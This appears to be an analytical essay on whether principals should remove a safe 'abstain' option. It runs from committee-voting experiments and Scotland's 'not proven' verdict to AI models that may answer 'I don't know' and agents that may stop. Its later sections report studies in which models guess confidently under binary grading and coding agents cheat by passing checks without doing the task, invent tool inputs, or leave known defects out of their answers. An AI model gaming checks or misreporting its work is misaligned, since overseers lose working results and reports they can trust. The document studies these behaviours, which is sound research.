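A principal can require everyone to take part but let them say they have no view. In *The Case for Nil Votes*, Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro added a "nil vote" to the ballot in an experiment where some voters were uninformed. As they predicted, it reduced uninformed and invalid votes whether or not voting was compulsory. However, this option again lets people avoid taking a position, which compulsion had prevented, so it probably also weakens their incentive to become informed.

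### Whether effort follows price, group size and voting rule

Großer and Seebauer used a single price and a single accuracy. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim varied both in a similar experiment with 368 students in Pittsburgh (*Voting with endogenous information acquisition*, 2017). Everyone had to vote, the majority decided, and each member earned 100 points if the decision was correct. The next table compares the results with the predictions for members who make no mistakes.

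| Group size | Signal accuracy | Price | Bought a signal: predicted | Bought a signal: observed | Correct decisions: predicted | Correct decisions: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 5 | 100% | 70% | 78% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 8 | 100% | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 25 | 0% | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 5 | 67% | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 8 | 0% | 51% | 50% | 71% |
| 13 | 0.7 | 8 | 0% | 46% | 50% | 76% |
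| 3 | 1 | 8 | 83% | 82% | 98% | 99% |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 45% | 56% | 90% | 95% |

The theory predicted behavior well when a signal revealed the truth. When signals were noisy, members of small groups bought too few, and members of large groups bought far more than was in their own interest. Some of these predictions depend on tiny differences in earnings. In a group of three, a signal that costs 8 points is worth 8.4 to a member whose colleagues both buy one, so a student who did not buy it gave up less than half a cent.

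This explanation fits the purchases in larger groups less well. At the observed rate of buying, a signal in a group of seven returned about 5.5 points to the member who had paid 8 for it, but about 38 to the whole group. Free-riding was therefore weaker than predicted, and groups of thirteen were right more often than groups of three. With perfect signals, however, larger groups did slightly worse, as theory predicts. A principal who appoints only as many members as the theory says will investigate may therefore choose too small a committee when the evidence is noisy, though the result may not carry over to offices, where investigating takes hours of reading rather than a few cents.

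Bhattacharya and colleagues considered whether students ignored the rest of the group. A student who thought he was deciding alone would value a signal with 0.7 accuracy at 20 points, so he would pay 8 for it in a group of any size. This would explain the purchases in large groups, but not why some students in groups of three paid 25. They conclude that the best explanation is a combination of mistakes and risk aversion.

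Behavior varied widely between people. In the groups of seven at a price of 8, 39 percent of students bought a signal in every round and 29 percent never did. A rule that changes average behavior may therefore have no effect on many of the people it covers.

Theory also predicts that the number of votes needed for a decision affects how much members investigate. Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues tested this in *Ignorance and bias in collective decisions* (2020). Each member privately knew what information would cost them and could abstain, and the group decided either by majority or by unanimity. As predicted, members were more likely to buy information under majority rule. Contrary to the theory, many voted without any information, and these members were also much less likely to buy it.

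The result can reverse when a committee gathers its evidence together. In Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues' *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (2022), 254 participants watched a display of the probability that one of two answers was right. The display became more informative with time, and waiting cost 40 cents a minute. A correct answer paid 2 dollars. In groups of three, members saw the same display, bore the same cost and received the same reward, so they had no reason to free-ride. In theory, they should stop when one answer is 81 percent likely to be right, whichever voting rule they use.

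| Who decides when to stop | Average wait in seconds | Average probability of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, under any rule | 39 | 81% |
| One person | 34 | 77% |
| Two of three members | 23 | 73% |
| All three members | 47 | 82% |

Groups that needed unanimity waited twice as long as groups that decided by majority. Reshidi and colleagues explain that a unanimous group has to wait for the member who is hardest to convince, even if each person behaves as they would alone. To test this, they combined the choices of people who had decided alone into simulated groups of three. These closely matched the real groups under unanimity, but under majority rule the real groups were faster. Their members may have hurried to vote before the other two ended the round without them.

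Participants also required less certainty the longer they waited. Some stopped when the two answers were almost equally likely, although they had earlier passed up a chance to stop when one answer was nearly 80 percent likely. When groups had to fix their waiting time in advance, majority groups chose 36 seconds on average, though 30 would have been best. This hurt members, who paid for the time, but made majority decisions slightly more accurate. A principal who does not bear the cost of waiting could therefore gain by fixing the waiting time before anyone sees the evidence. Members did best when they gathered evidence step by step and had to decide unanimously. *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (2025), the published version, also finds that unanimity served them better than majority rule.

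*The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) finds, both in theory and in an experiment, that under some conditions voters support buying public information more often than their own willingness to pay would suggest.

### Surveys that leave out "no opinion"

Surveys restrict people's options in a similar way when they don't offer "no opinion" as an answer. Leaving it out could make people think harder, or make those without opinions answer at random. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) compared these possibilities in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments in three household surveys.

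People with less education were the most likely to choose the no-opinion option. People also chose it more often late in the interview, when their answers were secret, and when they put little effort into answering, which suggests that some used it to avoid work. Krosnick and colleagues found that leaving the option out did not make answers worse on average, whether they measured consistency over time or response to a deliberate change in the question. The extra answers were therefore not mostly noise, but withholding the option did not necessarily make people think more, because they may have reported opinions they already had.

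Factual questions show more clearly whether the extra answers reflect knowledge. In *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"* (2011), Robert Luskin and John Bullock discouraged "don't know" answers to questions about politics in two national surveys. People choosing from a list gave many more correct answers, but most of the increase came from lucky guesses. The increase was real but small when people had to answer in their own words.

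A respondent in an interview can search his memory but usually cannot look for new information. Removing the "don't know" option can get him to report some knowledge that he was too lazy or too unsure to offer, but it can't give him new knowledge. A principal who counts correct answers without correcting for guesses will overestimate what she has gained.

### Scotland's "not proven" verdict

Scottish criminal courts had three verdicts for centuries: guilty, not guilty and not proven. The last two were both acquittals with the same legal effect. The Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025, which the Scottish Parliament passed in September 2025, abolishes "not proven" for trials that begin from 1 January 2026. It also raises the number of jurors needed for a conviction from eight to ten out of fifteen.

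Ministers justified the reform by arguing that "not proven" had no clear definition, confused juries and the public, distressed victims and could leave a stigma on acquitted people. Making jurors more diligent was not the stated aim, although the reform superficially resembles Szalay's example of a judge who has no compromise verdict.

The theory also gives little reason to expect that removing the "not proven" verdict will make jurors more diligent. A juror who has not followed the evidence can still acquit, with the same consequence for the defendant as before. The reform gives him more reason to follow the evidence only if he feels less comfortable with "not guilty" than he did with "not proven".

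Before the reform, the Scottish Government commissioned a large study of mock juries, which Rachel Ormston, James Chalmers and colleagues report in *Scottish Jury Research* (2019). Almost a thousand members of the public formed 64 juries, watched a filmed rape or assault trial and deliberated. The researchers varied the number of verdicts, the jury size and the majority required. Jurors understood "not proven" inconsistently, and some treated it as a compromise that could end deliberations. When "not proven" was not available, more jurors favored a guilty verdict in these finely balanced cases.

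Removing the compromise verdict therefore seems to have moved some jurors toward conviction, but this does not show that they considered the evidence more carefully. Staged trials have no true answer, so the study could not measure whether verdicts became more accurate. Real trials will not easily show the effect of the change either, because the new verdicts took effect together with a higher majority for conviction, which makes convictions less likely.

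### When people do less because of a restriction

Restrictions may also change how an agent feels about the task. In Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the agent received 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the principal received twice the number given up. The principal first decided whether to require a small minimum or leave the agent free. Agents gave up about 17.5 points on average when required to give up at least 10, and about 23 when left free. Most principals imposed no minimum.

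Agents tended to take the minimum as a sign of distrust. They gave up more when the experiment's rules imposed the same minimum than when the principal chose it. This suggests that a general rule may cause less resentment than a restriction that a manager imposes on one subordinate.

The effect has not replicated reliably. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the treatments with low and medium minimums four times, with 476 participants in total, in *Hidden costs of control*. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones, because the negative reactions were mostly small and usually did not outweigh the direct benefit of the minimum. Resentment is therefore probably a risk for a principal to watch for rather than a reason to avoid restrictions altogether.

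These experiments also restrict different choices than a ban on a safe middle option does. Falk and Kosfeld's minimum rules out the most selfish choices of an agent who knows everything relevant, and an agent who resents it can respond by giving up less. An agent who resents a ban on the safe option could investigate less, but he would then bear a larger share of the risk himself.

### Which predictions held

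The theory predicted the direction of people's behavior better than the exact numbers. When information was cheap, people bought more of it if they could not abstain, and they bought less as its price rose. They free-rode less than predicted when signals were noisy. Voting rules that in theory should not have mattered had large effects on how long groups gathered evidence.

None of these experiments tests Szalay's basic case, in which a single agent who decides alone loses a safe middle option. But they show that many agents may remain uninformed after a ban. In Großer and Seebauer's experiment, more than half of group members voted without a signal even when they could not abstain. A principal who removes the safe option should expect some agents to guess, and should weigh the harm from their guesses against the benefit from those who investigate.

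## Deciding whether an AI model may answer "I don't know"

In the laboratory committees, a ban on abstaining produced more guesses as well as more investigation. Developers of language models also have to choose whether to allow abstention. A model that receives a factual question can answer from what it learned in training, look for more evidence, or abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". To look for evidence, it can call a search tool, reason for longer, or answer twice and compare the answers. Abstaining is the middle option, worse than a right answer but less harmful than a wrong one. The principal, here the developer or operator, can remove that option with an instruction, an answer format that has no place for it, or a training reward that gives it no credit.

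### When a ban on abstaining pays

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. The model is trained on the same payoffs, minus a penalty for searching. Without a search, the model's best guess is right half of the time, so a guess is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1 on average. A search finds the answer with probability *s* and otherwise leaves the model with the same one-half chance of guessing right.

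If the model may abstain, it scores 0 without a search and *s* on average with one. If it may not, it scores −1 without a search and *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1 on average with one. The value of information is therefore *s* without the ban on abstaining and 2*s* with it. When *s* is 0.6, these values are 0.6 and 1.2, so the ban makes the model search if the cost of searching is between them. The table shows what the user gets.

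| | May abstain, s = 0.6 | May not abstain, s = 0.6 | May abstain, s = 0.4 | May not abstain, s = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model searches with or without the ban | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| The model searches only under the ban | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| The model never searches | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The ban helps the user only if it changes the model's behavior and the search succeeds more than half the time. When *s* is 0.4, the ban still makes the model search, but too many searches fail and end in a guess. A model that would have searched anyway loses the chance to abstain after a failed search, so the user's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

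Higher stakes make the ban a stronger incentive to search but also riskier for the user. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 instead of 3, a guess is worth −4, and the ban makes a search worth five times as much to the model. But the user then gains only if the search succeeds more than 80 percent of the time.

Unanswerable questions further weaken the case for the ban. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some real questions are unanswerable however well a model searches and reasons. The user loses 3 whenever the model gives a definite answer to one of these, while the ban gains her only 0.2 on each answerable question when *s* is 0.6, so one unanswerable question in sixteen is enough to cancel the gain.

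All this assumes that the model's training penalized errors. If a wrong answer earned 0, the same as an abstention, a guess would be worth 0.5 to the model, so it would guess by default and never abstain. Banning abstention would then change nothing, and the search would be worth 0.3 to the model either way.

A penalty in the training reward can discourage a model from searching, and so can the difficulty of the search. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Answer or to Abstain* that models lean towards "lazy refusal" because searching in several steps is harder than writing a short message declining to answer.

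### How grading trains models to guess

Most models have probably learned under rules that never reward saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many confident false statements to binary grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Under this rule, "I don't know" scores 0, while any answer with some chance of being right scores more than 0 on average. Even a model with no information about someone's birthday does better to name a date, because it will be right about one time in 365.

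Developers face the same pressure when they choose between models. Kalai and colleagues imagine one model that always signals its uncertainty correctly and another that differs only in guessing when unsure. The guessing model scores higher on any test with binary grading. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, offered partial credit, but under its instructions, an abstention might still score below a fair answer containing factual errors.

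*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a successor to this work, shows how much the grading can hide. It reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns of the table give the score per 100 questions under two different penalties for an error.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 0 | Score if an error costs 3 |
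|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.6 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 16.0 | −46.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told never to abstain | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | 21.8 | −208.3 |

Binary grading ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. When GPT-5-mini was instructed never to abstain, it complied, and gave 5.8 more right answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Banning abstention would therefore have been better only if the benefit of one right answer made up for the harm of almost ten wrong ones.

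In training experiments, binary rewards quickly reduced abstention. *EchoSpec* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to use a search tool, with a reward only for answers that exactly matched the correct one. On questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted, the model's abstention rate fell from 47 percent to between 3 and 14 percent within 100 training steps.

### The confidence above which an answer pays

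Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0, and an error costs *L*. Answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive when

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises this threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 percent. The penalty *L* for a threshold *t* is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The 2025 paper pairs a threshold of 75 percent with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. Binary grading is the case *t* = 0.

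Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question. One model can then be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Without a stated rule, a model that answers rarely and one that answers often can each be best under some penalty, so neither is clearly better overall. Kalai and colleagues would add these rules to the leading tests rather than create additional specialized tests of false statements, which developers can ignore.

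Other scoring rules give the same threshold. The *Nature* study mostly uses one that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an error and *t* for an abstention. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for an error. It also notes that such a rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model estimates *p* correctly.

These rules agree on when to answer but differ in how much they reward searching. The next table applies them to the worked example, with *s* = 0.6 and, where the model may abstain, a threshold of 75 percent.

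| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Reward without a search | Reward with a search | Value of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −3 | Not allowed | −1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If training deducts 0.2 points for each search, a model would search under binary grading or with a 3-point penalty for errors, but not if it received 0.75 points for abstaining. Replacing binary grading with credit for abstaining could therefore reduce both errors and searching. A developer can avoid the drop in searching by penalizing errors instead, or by lowering the deduction for each search in proportion.

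Binary grading is also a mild version of the ban on abstaining. When a model may not abstain, scoring a right answer 1 and a wrong answer −3 is the same as scoring them 4 and 0 and then subtracting 3 from every score. The heavier penalty therefore only makes a right answer count for more relative to the effort of searching.

### Checks that only reveal doubt

If a model may not answer "I don't know", a search that can find the right answer becomes more valuable, but there is no value in a check that can only show that an answer is unreliable, because the model has to answer anyway.

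The *Nature* study tested a check of this kind on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Suppose that in the worked example the two answers agree 60 percent of the time, and that the model's answer is right in 80 percent of those cases and in 5 percent of the others. A model that answers only when the two agree scores 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 3) = 0.12, compared with 0 if it always abstains. A model that has to answer every time scores −1 with or without the check. The technician's sensor in the repair problem likewise lost its value when the owner banned the patch.

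The results fit this reasoning. When the questions did not mention scoring, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, so a developer whose model competes on accuracy would leave it out. But if each error lost a point, the check raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 28 points per 100 questions. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero, where the models used it to choose the better of the two answers.

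### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

A principal can state a penalty in the prompt without retraining the model. In the *Nature* study, the four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

In other experiments, models responded less to penalties for wrong answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalties rose, even when instructed to use their own stated confidence to decide whether to answer. On a very hard test, their scores could have improved if an outside rule had made them abstain whenever that confidence fell below the best threshold. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), telling models that an error on a medical question would lose them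 25 points hardly changed how often they abstained. Some models did respond to penalties on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o abstained about 21 percent of the time at a penalty of 100.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that GPT-4o, without any stated rule, is as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence is about 77 percent. That corresponds to a penalty of about 3.3 for errors, so a model may already be cautious before the principal says anything about them.

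*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far that separates permission to abstain from the size of the penalty. Moon gave 1,000 short questions to 12 versions of small open models. With a stated threshold of 75 percent, the models abstained 20 percent of the time on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the abstention rate by less than one point, when it should have increased it.

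Moon also checked whether the models' decisions were consistent. A model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a higher one, but some versions broke this rule on up to 40 percent of the questions. In another test, the prompt gave the models a candidate answer, its probability of being right and the threshold, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, they scored 0.037.

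These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so the result may not generalize to them. It does show that a principal can misread a high abstention rate. A model may abstain because the prompt mentions abstaining, and removing the mention might then produce guesses without making the model any more careful.

For comparison, Moon also tested a rule under which the principal, instead of the model, estimates the probability that each answer is right and withholds those below the threshold. This rule beat the models' own choices at a threshold of 50 percent when the principal could calibrate her estimates on the questions at hand. When she calibrated them on a different set of questions, the rule did worse than the simple "I abstain" line at 75 percent.

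### Training with a separate reward for abstaining

Developers can also build the penalty into training. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question several times and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. They scored a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward that scored an abstention −1 too.

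The algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group. If one attempt abstains and another is wrong, the binary reward gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. With separate rewards, the abstention scores above the average and becomes more frequent. If some attempt in the group is right, the abstention usually scores below the average and becomes less frequent. So the model learns to abstain mostly on questions it can't answer.

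The table gives the averages over four sets of questions for models with access to retrieved documents. The abstention figures are the remainder.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None beyond the released model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Separate rewards | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
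| Qwen2.5 7B | None beyond the released model | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Binary reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Separate rewards | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Separate rewards reduce errors far more than they reduce right answers. But a penalty of 1 trains the model to answer whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. For a user who loses 3 from each error, both models would still score below zero, so the training penalty has to match the harm that errors do.

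Teaching by example is cruder than using separate rewards. In R-Tuning, developers find the questions that a model never answers correctly and train it to reply "I don't know" to them. Without retrieved documents, this cut Qwen2.5 7B's wrong answers from 61.4 to 11.3 percent, but it also cut right answers from 22.7 to 9.8 percent. Separate rewards gave almost twice as many right answers, 18.6 percent, with slightly more wrong ones, 12.9 percent.

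Rewarding abstention can also make an agent abstain on almost every question. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the same Qwen model as a search agent that looks up Wikipedia articles, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for an error. When they added a reward of 0.05 for abstaining and trained it from scratch, it abstained on 99.9 percent of questions and got none right. Without that reward it got 49 percent right, so its average reward was about ten times higher. This probably happened because an untrained agent often fails in every attempt at a question, and the algorithm then favors abstaining, however small the reward.

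This did not happen when the agent had first learned from 5,000 examples of a stronger model searching. The table shows the results after this training. Its last column gives the score per 100 questions for a user who loses 3 points from each error.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | −75.6 |
| 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | −33.1 |
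| 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | −11.0 |
| 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 2.7 |
| Varies by question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | −30.8 |

The scores follow the threshold formula, since a penalty of 3 calls for a reward of 0.75 and the two largest rewards do best.

In the last row, Zhang and colleagues first measured how often the agent answers each training question correctly. They then gave a smaller reward for abstaining on questions where it often succeeds, and reduced the reward further whenever the agent abstained more than expected. A "courage" setting shifts the balance towards answering. At the setting in the table, answering has the higher expected reward once the chance of success exceeds about 25 percent, before the correction for excess abstentions. Compared with a fixed reward of 0.2, this gave about four more right answers per 100 questions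 with almost the same number of errors. Reducing the reward resembles Szalay's fine on the middle option, which makes the safe choice less attractive without removing it. The setting that Zhang and colleagues prefer suits a user who minds errors less than the user in the worked example does.

### Whether penalties lead to more searching

In the worked example, a heavier penalty on errors makes a search more valuable, but the experiments show little sign that models respond by searching better. If the reward for abstaining had improved how Zhang and colleagues' agent searched, the agent should have found more right answers. Instead, its share of right answers fell at every step, and its errors disappeared because it withheld answers. Wei and colleagues' models also gave fewer right answers with separate rewards than with the binary one.

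Binary rewards do not guarantee a thorough search either. *EchoSpec* tested three search agents on results crowded with "echoes", which fill the top places and lead agents to stop searching early. The share of attempts that reached the primary evidence fell from 53–72 percent with one echo to 20–31 percent with eight. The agents weighed the evidence well once they had it, and *EchoSpec* attributes the early stopping to training questions that never rewarded searching past the first results.

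Many models search too much on questions that have no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because of missing information, false premises or unknown facts. A search tool raised average accuracy on the answerable half from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but lowered the average share of correct abstentions on the other half from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. When o4-mini could make more searches, its accuracy stopped improving at about seven searches, while its abstentions kept getting worse. Models were better at abstaining when the search results contained evidence against the question's premise.

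A ban on abstaining would push such a model further in the wrong direction. If a principal wants more searching on particular questions, she can reward it directly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists training methods that reward each retry or each extra search. *SAAS* (2026) instead penalizes every search on questions that a model can answer unaided, but not searches on questions that need them. It applies the penalty only when the answer is fully correct, so that the model doesn't stop searching before it has learned to search well.

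### What tests of abstention find

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable or outdated. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it targeted. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models answered problems even when their internal signals indicated that there was no solution. This suggests that training had suppressed abstention but not the information needed for it.

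The AA-Omniscience test subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranked GPT-6 Astra first in September 2026 with 44 out of 100, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67 percent of the questions correctly, so it must have been wrong on about 24 percent. A user who gained 1 point from each correct answer and lost 3 from each error would get 67 − 72 = −5 points per 100 questions, slightly worse than the 0 from a model that always abstained. The test subtracts only 1 point for an error, so it gave the model less reason to abstain than that user would want.

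A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate of false answers, 1 percent. A model can reach a rate this low by abstaining on almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. A principal should therefore compare models on their right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

### Measuring what forced answers are worth

A principal can test her own model on questions whose answers she knows, once with permission to abstain and once without. Banning abstention is worthwhile if the answers that replace abstentions are right more often than the threshold *t*, which is 75 percent in the worked example. If the model's search succeeds 60 percent of the time and it guesses when the search fails, it is right 80 percent of the time, so the ban is worthwhile. If the search succeeds only 40 percent of the time, the model is right 70 percent of the time, which is below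 the threshold.

The table applies this check to the experiments above, counting per 100 questions.

| Change that removed abstentions | Extra right answers | Extra wrong answers | Share of extra answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, instruction never to abstain | 5.8 | 55.9 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary instead of separate rewards | 7.8 | 28.9 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, binary instead of separate rewards | 10.3 | 35.5 | 22% |
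| Qwen2.5 7B search agent, reward for abstaining 0 instead of 0.8 | 12.6 | 30.3 | 29% |

In all four cases, the ban would hurt any user for whom an error does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good. Three of the rows compare models that were trained differently, so they give only a rough estimate of the ban's effect. The search agent did best, which fits the idea that forced answers are more useful when the model can search for information. Even so, its extra answers would have to be right more than twice as often as they were to justify a ban at a penalty of 3.

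Accuracy over all questions hides this problem because it rises whenever a forced guess happens to be right. The principal should score forced answers separately and include unanswerable questions in the sample at the rate real users ask them.

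## Deciding whether an AI agent may stop, ask or refuse

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running programs or booking travel. An agent that can't finish a task can stop and report this, ask the principal a question, or refuse. A principal who wants more work done may be tempted to remove these options.

The three options serve different purposes. Stopping is the safe default for an agent that has found no solution, much like abstaining on a question. Asking is a way to investigate, because the person who set the task may know something the agent doesn't. Refusing prevents harm that this person may not mind causing. The stakes are also higher when an agent acts than when it answers questions, since a user can ignore a wrong answer but can't always restore a deleted file.

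### Why the theory transfers badly

In Szalay's model, the principal sees which action the agent takes and can rule out any action, as when a judge may only convict or acquit. Telling an AI agent that it must finish the task does not restrict its options in this way, because the agent may still pass the principal's checks without doing the work, invent a missing detail, or use access that nobody meant to give it. In an earlier test that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite in *AgentAbstain*, agents that lacked information made up inputs for their tools instead of asking.

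A small change to the search example shows how this affects a ban. Suppose a coding agent can make a thorough attempt at a repair, which succeeds with probability 0.6. A good repair is worth 1 to both parties, stopping is worth 0, and a hasty repair is worth −1 on average. The agent can also cheat by making an unfinished repair look finished. Training has made cheating slightly unattractive, so it is worth −0.2 to the agent, but it is worth −5 to the principal because she relies on a repair the agent didn't make. The table shows the principal's expected payoff.

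| Agent's cost of a thorough attempt | May stop | May not stop, cannot cheat | May not stop, can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.72 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 0.72 to 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −5 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

When the agent has a closed list of options, the ban doubles the value of a thorough attempt from 0.6 to 1.2, as in the search example. If the agent can cheat, it loses only 0.2 by skipping the attempt, so the attempt's value rises only to 0.72. The attempt is worth *s*(1 − *f*), where *s* is its chance of success and *f* is the agent's payoff from the best option it has left. The higher the payoff from the best way around the ban, the less the ban motivates the agent. With cheating possible, the ban hurts the principal here however much effort the attempt takes.

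Allowing an agent to stop doesn't help if it gains more from cheating than from stopping. The principal then has to make cheating less attractive or reward an honest report.

### Coding tasks that no honest agent can finish

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat when they have no honest way to succeed. They took coding tasks from established tests and changed the checks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so any agent that passed the checks must have broken the instructions.

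GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of one set of 349 tasks from real software projects, and o3 cheated on 49 percent. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of another version of these tasks, in which the checks contained a single wrong value, but on only 2.9 percent of short programming puzzles with the same kind of error. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

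Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task flag it for a person, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This option lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks only slightly.

The agents in the first condition already had strict instructions, adapted from a prompt that told them to stop and explain if a check was flawed. But they had to continue for a fixed number of turns, and they learned each time a submission failed. The flag let agents stop. In a related comparison, letting agents submit several times instead of once raised their success on solvable tasks from 80 to 83 percent and their cheating on impossible ones from 33 to 38 percent.

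The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on how often models cheated on the puzzles with contradictory checks. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85 percent of the time when Zhong and colleagues told them only to implement the function and leave the checks alone. The strictest wording, which told them to stop and explain any flawed check, lowered the rate to 1 percent for GPT-5 and 33 percent for o3. It made a much smaller difference on the software projects.

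These rates don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where most tasks have honest solutions. The principal has to estimate what share of her tasks have no honest solution. Suppose one task in a hundred is broken, the exit lowers cheating on broken tasks by 45 percentage points, and a cheat does five times as much harm as a finished task does good. The exit is then worth having if it makes the agent give up on fewer than about 2.3 percent of the sound tasks it would otherwise have finished. If one task in ten is broken, the limit rises to 25 percent.

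### Adding a channel for reports

An agent can be allowed to report a problem and then continue its task. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave coding agents a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority. The agents could still submit a solution after using it. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task. The nine coding problems were solvable, but each had a defective checker that could reject correct solutions or relied on wrong data.

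Eight models from five developers attempted each problem five times under each condition. In some conditions, a policy document prohibited cheating.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating | Runs in which it used the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | – |
| One sentence against cheating in the prompt | 16.9% | – |
| Reporting channel | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy document | 9.7% | – |
| Policy document and reporting channel | 5.3% | 26.4% |

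The channel alone cut the odds of cheating to a little less than half, and the policy alone cut them to about a quarter. Together they cut the odds to about a ninth, as one would expect if they worked independently. This fits the worked example, in which a penalty makes cheating less attractive and the exit gives the agent an alternative.

With both the channel and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. One of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more with either measure alone than with neither. Agents solved about as many problems with both measures (52.5 percent) as with neither (50.6 percent), at about the same cost.

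The reports were also useful, since 153 of the 154 named the actual defect. Agents' visible reasoning or code comments raised a concern in 44 percent of all runs, but their submitted answers mentioned one in only 12 percent. Agents could always have described the defect in their answers, so a principal can't assume that an agent will report problems just because it can.

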